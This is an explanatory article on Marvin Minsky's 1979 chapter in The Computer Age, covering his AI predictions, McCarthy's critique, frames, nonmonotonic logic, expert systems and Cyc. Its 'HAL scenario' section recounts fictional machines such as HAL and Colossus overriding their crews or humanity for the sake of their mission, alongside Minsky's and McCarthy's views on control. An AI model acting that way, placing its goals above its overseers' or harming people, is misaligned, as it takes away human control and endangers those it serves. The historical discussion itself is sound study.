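# Marvin Minsky's 1979 outlook for artificial intelligence in The Computer Age

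## The book, the chapter and Minsky's earlier predictions

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s. His thirty-page chapter "Computer Science and the Representation of Knowledge" appeared in Michael Dertouzos and Joel Moses's *The Computer Age* (1979), a book on the outlook for the twenty years to 1999. In *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, he summarizes the chapter in one line as a discussion of the importance of common-sense knowledge.

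Common-sense knowledge means the everyday facts and expectations about objects, people, time and causes that almost everyone has, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a guest who puts on a coat is probably leaving. Knowledge representation is the study of how to store facts about the world so that a program can find them and reason with them. Minsky's circle at MIT thought both were central to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a revision of an earlier document Minsky had worked on, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert argued that intelligence rests on the ability to use large amounts of many kinds of knowledge, rather than on a few general principles. If that is right, a better all-purpose reasoning method won't advance AI much. Somebody has to supply the knowledge, and the program has to find the relevant piece when it is needed.

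Minsky began by studying how networks of nerve cells could learn. A 1952 report describes the hardware of his SNARC, a learning machine that imitated such a network, and his 1954 doctoral dissertation at Princeton was on the same subject. "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961) mapped out a research programme that emphasised symbolic descriptions. A 1974 memo proposed "frames", data structures that each hold what is typical of some object or situation. By 1979 Minsky had worked on machine intelligence for about 25 years, had led one of the best-known AI laboratories in the world, and held a named chair at MIT.

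### A bicentennial book

*The Computer Age* was the sixth of the MIT Bicentennial Studies, named for the United States bicentennial in 1976. In the series, MIT people and their guests wrote about science and its consequences. Other volumes listed on CiNii's *MIT Bicentennial studies* page cover the social impact of the telephone, air pollution control, and linguistic theory. Dertouzos had directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science since 1974, according to the *Michael L. Dertouzos Extended Biography*. A Japanese translation of the book followed in 1980.

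The publisher's summary promises chapters from "twenty leading authorities", and the table of contents bears the number out. Twenty people wrote 22 chapters, because two of them came back at the end to answer a critic. The chapters fall into five parts:

1. Prospects for the individual, with chapters on the home, art, personal automation, "convivial" computing, learning and government.
2. Trends in traditional computer uses, meaning business and science.
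3. Socioeconomic effects and expectations. Here the sociologist Daniel Bell wrote on the information society, Herbert Simon on centralization and Kenneth Arrow on the economics of information.
4. Trends in the underlying technologies.
5. Critiques, in which Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the idea of a computer revolution, and Bell and Dertouzos replied.

Minsky's chapter is in part four. It follows chapters by Robert Noyce, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, on hardware; B.O. Evans on communications; and Marvin Denicoff on software. Alan Perlis's chapter on research frontiers in computer science comes next.

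Noyce could forecast hardware by extending the decline in transistor costs, but nobody had a comparable trend line for common sense or the rest of Minsky's subject.

The book's subtitle gives a twenty-year horizon, and library catalogues file the volume under "Computer systems – Forecasts for 1979-1999". Neither commits Minsky to a forecast for 1999, and the title of his chapter mentions no date. Richard A. Shaffer, who reviewed the book for *The Wall Street Journal*, found the MIT outlook "refreshingly cautious" in a field where optimism was the rule. His remark concerns the whole book, and it appears as a blurb on booksellers' pages such as AbeBooks, so it was selected for being favourable.

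### The draft of 1976

Minsky seems to have had a version of the chapter three years before it came out. In September 1976 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, sent Minsky comments on a paper for what McCarthy called the "Future Study". One of the paper's two main parts traced how ideas in AI had developed, and the other dealt with "the representation of knowledge", the same phrase that ends the chapter's 1979 title.

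McCarthy did not mention a book, so the link is an inference, but two more of his files from that year strengthen it. In *Comments on papers in Future of Computing* (1976), from March, he discussed Noyce's hardware estimates and asked how a trade-off in chip-making would look "in 20 years". In *Comments on Denicoff Paper* (1976), from November, he reviewed a history of computing by Marvin Denicoff. Noyce, Denicoff and Minsky wrote three of the five chapters in part four. McCarthy has no chapter in the book, and seems very likely to have been an outside reader for that part.

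The one rival candidate is "Automation and Artificial Intelligence", another forward-looking piece from 1976 in Minsky's list of publications. It appeared in an Office of Naval Research volume on the modern Navy, and Minsky describes it as a discussion of applications, chiefly of teleoperators (machines that a person works from a distance) and more intelligent machines. That is a poor match for a history of AI followed by a discussion of knowledge, so the 1976 draft is very probably the chapter.

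The printed chapter may still differ from the draft McCarthy read, since he asked for changes and Minsky had more than two years to make them. This account of the chapter relies on Minsky's one-line description, McCarthy's comments, and later authors' quotations from the printed text. McCarthy's comments are evidence only about the draft, and opinions Minsky expressed elsewhere in the 1970s can't be assumed to appear in the chapter just because they would fit there.

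### Minsky's record as a forecaster

Readers in 1979 had reason to be wary of predictions from AI's founders, including Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016) read many early predictions in their original context for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a background report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but says people often exaggerate how wild the best-known predictions were.

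Two of Minsky's earlier predictions are well documented. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This was a weak claim, since he said "may" and could expect to live for several more decades. His 1967 statement was much stronger. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for that forecast fell between 1992 and 1997, just inside the horizon of *The Computer Age*. The state of AI in the late 1990s is therefore a fair test of what Minsky expected in 1967, regardless of what he wrote in 1979.

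Other researchers made bold predictions too. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "explosion" of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had pushed his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine back to about 1994, give or take ten years. J.C.R. Licklider, another contributor to *The Computer Age*, was more careful. In 1960 he expected perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would think in partnership, but allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

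In his comments on Denicoff's paper, McCarthy offered an explanation for why such estimates are too short. He wrote that a scientist who counts only the difficulties he can recognize is bound to give an optimistic answer. The scientist should say that the job will take a given number of years if there are no other difficulties. Minsky's 1967 statement does not include this condition.

Critics most often hold a third prediction against Minsky, one he denied making. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. On that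 timetable the machine was due by 1978, a year before the book appeared.

There are good reasons to leave this quotation out of the record. Muehlhauser cites two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who both report that Minsky protested in writing when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky still called the quotation "made up". The rest of the article also seems unreliable. Darrach opened with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and pushing a block off a platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

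The only direct evidence for the quotation is its appearance in print and Darrach's report that colleagues found the timetable "somewhat wishful" and asked for fifteen years. The quotation is bolder than Minsky's genuine 1967 statement, but that statement was bold enough to make it believable. However, the same article reports that Minsky and Papert were starting a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and that Papert complained that it takes a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. If Darrach got that part right, the two men knew quite well how far computers were from reading Shakespeare.

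A 1972 survey is better evidence of what people in the field believed. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computing systems would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures are rounded). The evidence is limited because the group was small, the respondents apparently gave no confidence levels, and Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey until 2005. Still, nearly three-quarters put human-level machines beyond 1992. The confident prediction of fifteen years that Darrach heard two years before the survey was a minority view by 1972, if it wasn't one already.

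The public predictions mostly stopped after about 1973, partly because funding fell. The US military's research agency cut its spending on AI, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. The research had also stalled. Early AI programs worked on simplified versions of real tasks, such as stacking toy blocks. Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had handled the demonstrations didn't seem to work on anything larger.

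Historians disagree about how bleak these years were. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, dates AI's "boomtimes" from roughly 1975 to 1985. Both accounts can be true, because the boom was largely in expert systems, programs that apply many hand-written rules to one specialty, such as checking orders for computer equipment. Few people saw these as a step towards a machine with general intelligence. Minsky had doubts about them. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that he and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

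By 1981 Minsky's timetable had become too wide to be much of a prediction. Asked when a truly intelligent machine might arrive, he quoted McCarthy's answer, "four to 400 years". McCarthy had been giving versions of it since at least 1977, when he said five to 500 and explained that the field first needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order. In the 1997 interview Minsky said that this had also been his position around 1970. Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 to confirm this, and without one the claim is hard to accept given Minsky's 1967 statement.

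The 1979 chapter falls between Minsky's confident 1967 prediction of a generation and his 1981 estimate of four to 400 years. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. The absence of one by Minsky is weak evidence that the chapter put no date on human-level AI, since the compilers may have missed the chapter.

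## What the chapter argued and expected

Minsky's chapter seems to have been mostly about what AI lacked, with less on what might come of it. Minsky promised in the first sentence of the 1976 draft to discuss "the problems and promises that arise from the prospect of" AI, but McCarthy told him he had forgotten to. Minsky had instead recounted the opinions of science fiction writers, which McCarthy thought inadequate. He advised Minsky either to say more about the prospects or to change the introduction.

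Minsky wrote that computer science has such close ties with other subjects that "it is hard to see it as a thing in itself". The remark is much quoted in discussions of what computer science is, often without a page number. It probably comes from the 1979 chapter, though his 1970 Turing Award lecture, "Form and Content in Computer Science", is also a likely source. The chapter seems the better guess because the representation of knowledge belongs to psychology and philosophy as much as to computing.

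### Was AI making steady progress?

The draft's history of AI gave a picture of steady progress. McCarthy thought it reported the events correctly, but he was "somewhat doubtful" about that picture. He wrote that researchers had solved miniature versions of all the problems, but that the solutions hadn't yet led to a convincing theory. He expected people would have to solve the same problems again until they had such theories.

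A program that moves toy blocks shows how this could happen. It deals with only a few blocks on a table, nothing moves unless the program moves it, and the programmer can list every fact that matters. A robot clearing a real kitchen table has to cope with a half-full glass, a newspaper someone is still reading, and a cat that might jump up. It might need any of thousands of facts and has to find the few that matter at that moment. The blocks program never has to do this, so its success is very weak evidence of progress on the problem.

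If AI had advanced steadily for twenty years, it would be reasonable to expect similar progress over the next twenty. But if McCarthy was right, a list of solved problems is little help in estimating how much work remains, because most of them will come back in a harder form. Danny Hillis's experience of stalled research at MIT supports McCarthy.

McCarthy didn't think this was a reason to give up. He thought repeated attempts at the same problem were normal for a scientific question this hard. He distinguished himself from "the hostile critics of AI", and counted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Lighthill and Weizenbaum among them.

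McCarthy also complained about the draft as a whole. He thought Minsky's experience earned his opinions respect, but Minsky hadn't supported many of them with arguments, and McCarthy couldn't work out what some of them meant. He partly blamed the field, writing that so many important topics were still matters of opinion because the theory of intelligence was weak. His own comments had the same limitation, and he offered them as opinions.

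### Knowledge and creativity

Minsky picked out the draft's other main section, on knowledge, in his one-line summary of the printed chapter. McCarthy did not object to this section in his main comments. He was unlikely to quarrel with its aim, because he had wanted programs with common sense since the 1950s.

Minsky's theory of how to store such knowledge was changing when he wrote the chapter. His memo on frames came out in 1974. In a 1977 conference paper, "Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology", he proposed several theories of how the brain might handle knowledge and language. "K-lines" followed in 1980 with a theory of memory in which networks store knowledge by reactivating parts of earlier brain states. The chapter came out between the last two papers. Its summary doesn't tie it to any of the three works, so reading it as simply a restatement of frames would be a mistake.

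McCarthy's most technical comment was about creativity. He answered "No!" to the question of whether a machine can do more than its designer, but then took most of that back. He said a program can do nothing in a second that its designer couldn't do in a year "if he weren't so lazy", though in a few areas of arithmetic the designer might need a hundred years. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven million seconds, so McCarthy was conceding that a program could be roughly ten million times faster than its designer. He added that he would accomplish great things if AI could multiply his mental efforts by even a hundred, which in 1976 it could not.

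Minsky thought creativity was real, and more than a name for whatever nobody had programmed yet. He defined it as introducing a new element into a mental situation. An element is new if the thinker could not construct it, in certain standard ways, from what he or she has already considered.

Minsky's favourite example was a puzzle about a checkerboard of 64 squares from which the two white corner squares, diagonally opposite each other, have been removed. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes should be the right number for the 62 squares that remain. The puzzle is whether they can cover the board exactly.

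The obvious approach is to try arrangements of dominoes. There are a great many, and the failure of one doesn't prove that the next will fail. Counting colours settles the matter at once:

1. The full board has 32 white and 32 black squares. Without the two white corners it has 30 white and 32 black.
2. Adjacent squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one white square and one black.
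3. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 white squares, and the board has only 30.

No arrangement can work. The puzzle's rules concern only which squares a domino can cover and would apply equally to a board without colours, so counting the squares of each colour introduces a new element.

McCarthy admitted that the idea comes quickly to a mathematician with some practice at such problems. He concluded that creativity is relative to a stock of ideas, and that "easy creativity" exists. He thought AI researchers should study that first, beginning with a precise logical account of which concepts are immediately available to a thinker.

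This makes creativity partly a question about knowledge. A mathematician who has seen a colouring argument before only has to remember it and notice that it applies, while someone who has never seen one has to invent it. A large, well-organized store of knowledge would help a program remember such an argument, but it is much less clear that it would help the program invent one. McCarthy's definition at least separates remembering from inventing, which a general appeal to the importance of knowledge doesn't do.

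Minsky later took a similar approach in "Why People Think Computers Can't" (1982). He asked readers to set aside Einstein and Beethoven when they wonder whether a computer could be creative, warning that starting from a culture's most admired works leads into a "silly trap". There is no evidence that he got this idea from McCarthy, or that the 1979 chapter contains it.

### The HAL scenario

In the 1976 draft, Minsky discussed a "HAL scenario" along with other ideas from science fiction. HAL is the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and kills most of the crew. A later writer on technology quotes Minsky as "inclined to fear most the HAL scenario". The unusual phrase matches the one in McCarthy's comments, so the quotation very probably comes from the printed chapter. The word "most" suggests that Minsky had compared several scenarios.

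He explained a fear of this kind more fully in 1984. He wrote that with such powerful machines, the slightest accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. In his reading, HAL decides that human beings can't properly appreciate the mission they have given it. He also cited *Colossus*, in which a computer decides to save humanity from an unsuspected enemy at whatever cost. Both machines begin with a task that people would approve of. Darrach had already quoted Minsky in 1970 as worried that people "may not be able to control such immense mentalities", though that article is unreliable. The danger in the 1970 quotation is the machine's superior intelligence, whereas in 1984 it is a mistake in the design.

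McCarthy thought Minsky was taking the novelists too seriously. A writer needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, with something important at stake and a hero whose efforts decide the outcome. Real trouble with machines needn't look like that. Writers also have to keep their characters from thinking of an idea until the climax, even though it would often occur to most people years before the situation arose. A real space agency would presumably think about how to switch off a spaceship's computer before the launch.

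He also distinguished programs that give advice from programs with "operational powers", the power to act. He argued that nobody should give such powers to a poorly understood program where its actions could cause a disaster. By that rule, HAL should never have controlled the ship. Even when a program only gives advice, using it as a source of ideas is different from trusting and following it.

The rule is sensible but harder to apply than McCarthy's brief statement suggests. A person who always follows a program's advice has, in practice, handed it operational powers. A program's owners may also believe they understand it until it does something unexpected.

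McCarthy's last argument was that copying human motives into a computer would be both difficult and inappropriate. He doubted that people usually have one goal that governs all the others. A goal often starts as a kind of metaphor for something that once satisfied hunger or won approval. It then becomes independent of its origin, and people may pursue it even in opposition to what caused it. Tiredness changes the weight people give to their plans for the next five years. Human motives also evolved under conditions quite different from those of civilization, or even of a tribal society.

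Minsky instead wanted the program to obey its user and to be required to explain fully the consequences of every course of action it is considering. He thought this was attainable, but he still expected dangers, though different ones from those in the stories.

Obedience alone would not be enough, as one of Minsky's 1984 examples shows. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm follow their orders so literally that they resort to permanent tranquillizers and lobotomies. McCarthy's second requirement deals with this case, because the robots would have to describe the lobotomies before performing any. But every action has countless consequences, and to describe them usefully, a program needs the common-sense knowledge of which ones a person would care about. McCarthy's safeguard therefore depends on progress with common-sense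 knowledge, the problem Minsky thought so important.

If the quotation about HAL does come from the chapter, Minsky kept the scenario despite McCarthy's objections and stated a fear of his own in print, rather than only recounting what novelists thought. He may have written that sentence before McCarthy read the draft, so it doesn't prove that he revised the chapter.

### An outlook without dates

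Four statements bear on what Minsky expected, and two of them come only from the draft.

| Statement | Evidence | Date given | How firmly he held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense knowledge is important | Minsky's summary of the chapter | None | As his main point |
| The HAL scenario is the one to fear most | A later quotation, very probably from the chapter | None | Tentatively: he was "inclined" to fear it |
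| The prospect of AI brings problems and promises | McCarthy's quotation from the draft | None | Apparently as something obvious |
| AI has made steady progress | McCarthy's description of the draft | Past only | Firmly enough for McCarthy to object |

None of these statements is a forecast like the one Minsky made in 1967, when he set a timescale of one generation for AI. Here he named a difficulty without giving a number of years. The first statement is about what researchers need, the second is a warning, and the last is about the past.

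This outlook sets no dates, so it can't be refuted by a missed deadline, but part of it can still be tested. If common-sense knowledge is a central obstacle, programs without it should go on failing at ordinary tasks however fast computers become. A machine that coped well with everyday life without anything that deserved the name of common sense would count against the claim. The warning about HAL is harder to test because it includes no estimate of how likely the scenario is.

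### Weizenbaum and the critics

The book included a critique by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's conversation. The critique appears in the book as "Once More: The Computer Revolution". Bell and Dertouzos replied to it, but Minsky did not. The title and the choice of respondents suggest that the argument was about what computers would do to society, with AI at most a part of it.

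Weizenbaum's other writing makes his quarrel with AI clearer. According to a University of St Andrews lecture on his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he attacked the use of AI in some situations, not the possibility of AI. He also attacked what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating every question as one about efficient means. One of his examples was a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that a moral objection wasn't enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

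Weizenbaum's worry differs from the HAL scenario. McCarthy would withhold power from a program that people don't understand well. Better understanding would remove that objection but not Weizenbaum's, because a program can work exactly as its designers intended and still be the wrong thing to use.

Weizenbaum was also unimpressed by the discovery that programs need knowledge. In October 1983 he reviewed Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation*, which promoted expert systems, for The New York Review of Books. With heavy irony, he summarized one of the book's claims as being that computers meant to intervene in some real activity would do better "if they had some knowledge of the domain". A letter published in reply in the same magazine called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor.

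The joke works well against the claim that a medical program should know some medicine, but less well against Minsky, who was concerned with knowledge that belongs to no specialty. A programmer can get medical facts from doctors and textbooks, but very few textbooks explain everyday facts, such as that a dropped cup falls.

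## Common-sense knowledge: Minsky's proposal and its results by 2000

People constantly use everyday facts without noticing. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) showed how many of these facts a reader needs to understand even a simple sentence such as "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." He adapted the example from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

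A listener knows at once that "he" means Fred, though the grammar would also allow the waiter. Fred is a customer in a restaurant, a few feet from a working waiter. Fred wants potato chips, not wood chips, and has no particular chips in mind. He expects a single portion within a few minutes and will start eating it soon after. The two speak the same language. Fred is at least two years old, since he can talk, and the waiter is probably at least fifteen. The scene takes place after 1853, the date Minsky gives for the invention of potato chips. Fred also assumes that the waiter infers all of this.

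The sentence states none of these things, and any of them could be wrong. A Londoner would picture hot fried potatoes, so the inference about 1853 would fail. To understand the sentence, a program therefore needs many assumptions and a way to drop those that turn out to be false.

Minsky's best-known answer was the frame, which he had proposed in his 1974 memo.

### A birthday party as a frame

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that most theories in AI and psychology had cut knowledge into pieces too small to explain the speed of ordinary thought. He proposed a larger piece, the frame, which represents a whole situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. The top level of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for the details, and each slot can have conditions on what may fill it, such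 as that the filler must be a person.

Most slots have a default value, which is used until better information replaces it. When people read that John kicked the ball, they tend to imagine a ball of a particular size and colour, or at least a purpose for the kick. Minsky guessed that human memory never stores a frame with its slots empty.

His party frame follows American customs of the time:

| Slot | Default or condition |
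|---|---|
| Clothes | Sunday best |
| Present | No default, but it must please the host, and the guest must buy and wrap it |
| Games | Hide and seek, pin the tail on the donkey |
| Decorations | Balloons, favours, crêpe paper |
| Meal | Cake, ice cream, soda, hot dogs |
| Cake | Candles to blow out, a wish, the birthday song |
| Ice cream | The standard three flavours |

Minsky applied the frame to a story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party. She wonders if he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy Jack a present and has no money, although neither "present" nor "money" occurs in the story. A program with frames could get there as follows:

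1. The invitation leads the program to select the party frame from memory.
2. The program puts Jack in the slot for the host and Jane in the slot for the guest. The frame also lists a guest's usual worries, such as whether the host will like the present and where to get the money for it. Jane's thought about the kite matches the worry about pleasing the host, so the kite fills the slot for the present.
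3. Defaults supply what the story leaves out. The program assumes that there will be a cake and that Jane will have to dress up.
4. The piggy bank has a frame of its own, which includes the ways of getting money out of one: using a key, breaking it or shaking it. A silent bank is an empty one, and this bears on the party frame's question about money.
5. If the story goes on to mention pizza, pizza replaces the hot dogs. The other defaults stay as they were.

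A program can use the same mechanism to work out what a pronoun refers to. A friend warns Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her "take it back". Grammatically, "it" could be Jack's old kite. But a frame for buying presents can include a slot for returning them, which requires a recent purchase, a shop and a sales slip. Only the new kite fits, and the program never has to consider the old one.

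Sometimes the whole frame fits badly. Suppose the guests at a party are all over fifty, somebody makes a speech about forty years of service, and there are no games. The program should first look for an excuse, an explanation that saves the frame. Minsky's examples include a table with only three visible legs, where a chair may be hiding the fourth, and a chair that is much too small, which may be a toy. If no excuse works, the program should switch to another frame and keep as many of the filled slots as it can. A switch to a retirement-party frame could keep the slots for the guest of honour, the present and probably the cake.

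Frames also fit inside one another. The party takes up part of a day, and its meal fills the slot for that day's lunch. Minsky remembered a child who didn't seem to know this. After stuffing himself with party food, the child asked when he would get lunch.

### The gaps in the proposal

Choosing a frame looks easy in the story of Jane because the story begins with the words "birthday party", but most situations don't come with a label. Minsky wanted to link similar frames in a network organized like a road system, with a few typical frames as capitals and less typical ones around them as towns and villages. If a program tried the "chair" frame and it didn't fit, the program would follow a link for the particular difference it had found. But Minsky admitted that finding the right memory is as hard as solving any other puzzle. He also said that it depends on knowing how one's own knowledge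 is organized, which comes close to requiring common sense to retrieve common-sense knowledge.

Exceptions were another difficulty. In another of Charniak's stories, a goat wanders into a yard where Jack is painting and gets paint all over itself. Jack's mother sees the goat and asks, "Jack, did you do that?" "That" refers to the goat's being covered in paint, but no word in the story stands for it. Charniak had no specific mechanism for such cases. Minsky also asked whether the world was regular enough for anyone to prepare the right list of questions for each situation, and thought the answer was "mixed".

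The number of frames needed was also a problem. Somebody would have to write one for parties, one for piggy banks, one for returning goods to a shop, and so on for all of ordinary life. Minsky called building such a collection a major research problem in itself and said he had no easy plan for it.

Minsky acknowledged that he was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory", and that he discussed how slots and their conditions fit together as though it were obvious, when it wasn't. Charniak's thesis didn't fill the gap either, since it was a study rather than a working program. The party example shows what a program would need to do, but it is little evidence that a program could do it across thousands of situations.

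### The logicians' objection

Some researchers doubted that frames were a new idea. Patrick Hayes argued in 1980 that most of the proposal was "just a new syntax for parts of first order logic", as quoted in Nebel's reference entry *Frame-Based Systems*. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about all or some things of a given kind.

The translation is straightforward for anything that is true of every party. "Every birthday party has a host, who is a person" becomes:

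∀x (Party(x) → ∃y (Host(y, x) ∧ Person(y)))

In words, every party has a host who is a person. The slot becomes the relation "Host", and the condition on it becomes "Person". On this view, the frame is only a convenient way to lay out such formulas.

Defaults are harder to translate. "Every birthday party has a cake" is false, and a program that uses it as an axiom will derive a contradiction when given a party without one. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Minsky had already answered the objection with this point in an appendix to the frames paper, six years before Hayes's article was published.

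The appendix gives the example of crossing a road. A person shouldn't cross if a car is coming, but a program can't wait for proof that no car is coming, because there usually won't be any. A program written in the programming language Planner could instead try for a limited time to prove that a car was coming, and cross if it failed. Pure logic doesn't allow that step, because failing to prove something doesn't prove the opposite.

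Nearness raises a similar problem. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is usually near C. People know when to stop applying this rule, but a program that applies it without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else. Minsky complained that a logical system keeps its facts strictly separate from its rules of inference, and so has nowhere to put advice about when to use a fact. He even doubted that consistency was "necessary or even desirable" in a developing intelligence.

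Hayes seems right about the fixed parts of a frame, and Minsky about the defaults. The logicians' best response was to develop nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy published one in 1980. Nebel says researchers later used these logics to define exactly how one frame should inherit defaults from another.

Others kept to the fixed parts and developed "description logics". Given that a parent is a person with a child, and a grandmother is a woman with a child who is a parent, a program can work out that every grandmother is a parent. Even the simplest version of such reasoning can take impractically long in the worst case, but AT&T routinely used systems of this kind to configure equipment.

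Neither Minsky nor the logicians had much to say about how to choose the frame. A logician can show that a conclusion follows from a set of facts, but understanding Jane's story depends on picking out the few conclusions worth drawing. Minsky rightly complained that formal logic gave no way to discuss what a program *ought* to deduce in ordinary circumstances, but his own network of similar frames was only a sketch of an alternative.

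### Frames in expert systems

In the decade after the chapter, people mostly used frames to describe things much tidier than birthday parties. Fikes and Kehler (1985), in *The Role of Frame-Based Representation in Reasoning*, described KEE, a commercial tool for building expert systems. In KEE, a frame could describe trucks in general, with slots for height and length, and the frame for an individual truck inherited those slots. The builder could also add restrictions, as in an example where a truck must have at least sixteen wheels and its owner must be a male doctor or lawyer other than Fred.

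Frames in such tools described the objects, and if-then rules specified what to do about them. A rule for a power plant might close a valve if the pressure in a pump went above 400 pounds per square inch. The combination worked because rules are poor at defining what a pump is, and frames alone don't specify when to close a valve.

Later work left out much of Minsky's proposal. Fikes and Kehler observed that most of this work had treated frames as the system's database and left the control of reasoning to other parts. It kept the slots and the inheritance, and Nebel notes that object-oriented programming languages adopted the same principles. The excuses and the switching between frames, which were meant to deal with surprises, received far less attention; an engineer who has already decided that the object is a pump doesn't need them.

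That decision also limited the systems. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky observed that the most advanced programs could compete with human specialists yet couldn't do many things that seem easy to children. He thought this was because people name a specialty when they have found a model of some part of the world that works in isolation from everything else. The model's rules are reliable within that part of the world but meet more and more exceptions outside it.

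When a rule-based system failed, programmers usually added a rule, but each new rule was more likely than the last to interact with the existing ones in unforeseen ways. A typical successful commercial system had a few hundred rules. A program for diagnosing kidney disease could therefore improve at diagnosis for years and still lack common-sense knowledge about its patients, such as the fact that they might dislike needles.

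Minsky concluded that symbolic systems "don't yet show any 'common sense'". He didn't think neural networks were the answer either, since they learned a little but showed few signs of becoming smart. He blamed the search for a single best method. When students asked him in the 1960s and 1970s which representation was best, he told them the question needed more research. By 1990 he thought hard problems would require several representations at once, so that a program could switch to another when one failed.

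The frames paper already contained a version of this idea. In Minsky's example, a mechanic with a flat car battery uses two frames for the generator, one for a machine with a belt and pulley and one for a coil in a magnetic field. An electrical test may show that no current is flowing, but the mechanic has to repair the fault mechanically, perhaps by tightening a connection. By 1990, however, Minsky no longer expected frames, or any other single format, to be enough.

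### Cyc

Lenat's project, Cyc, was the most determined attempt to supply the missing knowledge. He began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. He aimed to write down what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know. Lenat hoped that a program with enough of this knowledge could learn the rest by reading.

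In 1995 he reported that the project had taken about a hundred person-years. The staff had defined around 100,000 concepts and entered about a million common-sense statements by hand, or roughly 10,000 statements per person per year and forty per working day. Their language began as a frame system and moved towards formal logic as they found more things that slots couldn't easily express. This change arguably gave some support to Hayes's view.

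Cyc could make connections that a search for matching words would miss. In one of Lenat's demonstrations, a request for a picture of someone smiling turned up a photograph whose caption described a man helping his daughter take her first step. The caption didn't mention smiling, so the program had to connect a child's first step with a parent's happiness, and happiness with a smile. Here a running program made the same kind of inference that Jane's story requires.

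A million statements may still have been far too few. Minsky estimated in 2000 that a person's knowledge of language alone comes to millions of units, and that vision, hearing, handling objects and social life each need a structure of similar size. But he thought the total was limited. He knew of no repeatable experiment in which people retained more than about one bit for every two seconds of prolonged learning, which implies at most a few megabytes a year. Any office computer in 2000 could have stored a lifetime of that. The hard part was getting the knowledge out of people's heads and into a usable form, not storing it.

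Even a complete list of general facts wouldn't have been enough. Lenat counted seven kinds of context that speakers share, and general knowledge of the world is only one of them. Others can't be entered in advance, such as what the speakers have just said, what each is trying to do at the moment, and what they remember doing together. General knowledge is still very useful, because Lenat reckoned that even in *Dracula*, 99.9% of the objects, events and relationships follow the rules of the real world.

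### Minsky's verdict in 2000

In 2000, sixteen years after Cyc began and a year after the end of the period that *The Computer Age* looked ahead to, Minsky wrote that no program could do most of the things young children can do, and that no computer could yet understand even a casual conversation. He used Lenat's examples in the article without assessing Cyc itself, but his claim about all programs applied to Cyc too.

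He again blamed the way programmers worked. They looked for the best way to represent a problem and the best procedure for solving it, and so produced millions of programs that could each do one thing. When a program's method failed, it had nothing else to try. A child building a toy house from blocks draws on knowledge of shape, balance, speed and time, and can approach the same difficulty in several ways.

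Minsky proposed a rough guide for choosing between methods, based on how many causes a situation has and how much each one matters. For example, millions of fibres support a person lying on a soft bed, and nobody would notice the loss of one, but the bed stands on four legs, and the loss of one matters a great deal. Statistical methods and neural networks suit problems like the fibres, while logic suits problems like the legs. Many everyday problems fall between the two, and for these Minsky recommended analogies with earlier cases. He conceded that little was known about the subject, and the guide doesn't tell a program how to count the causes.

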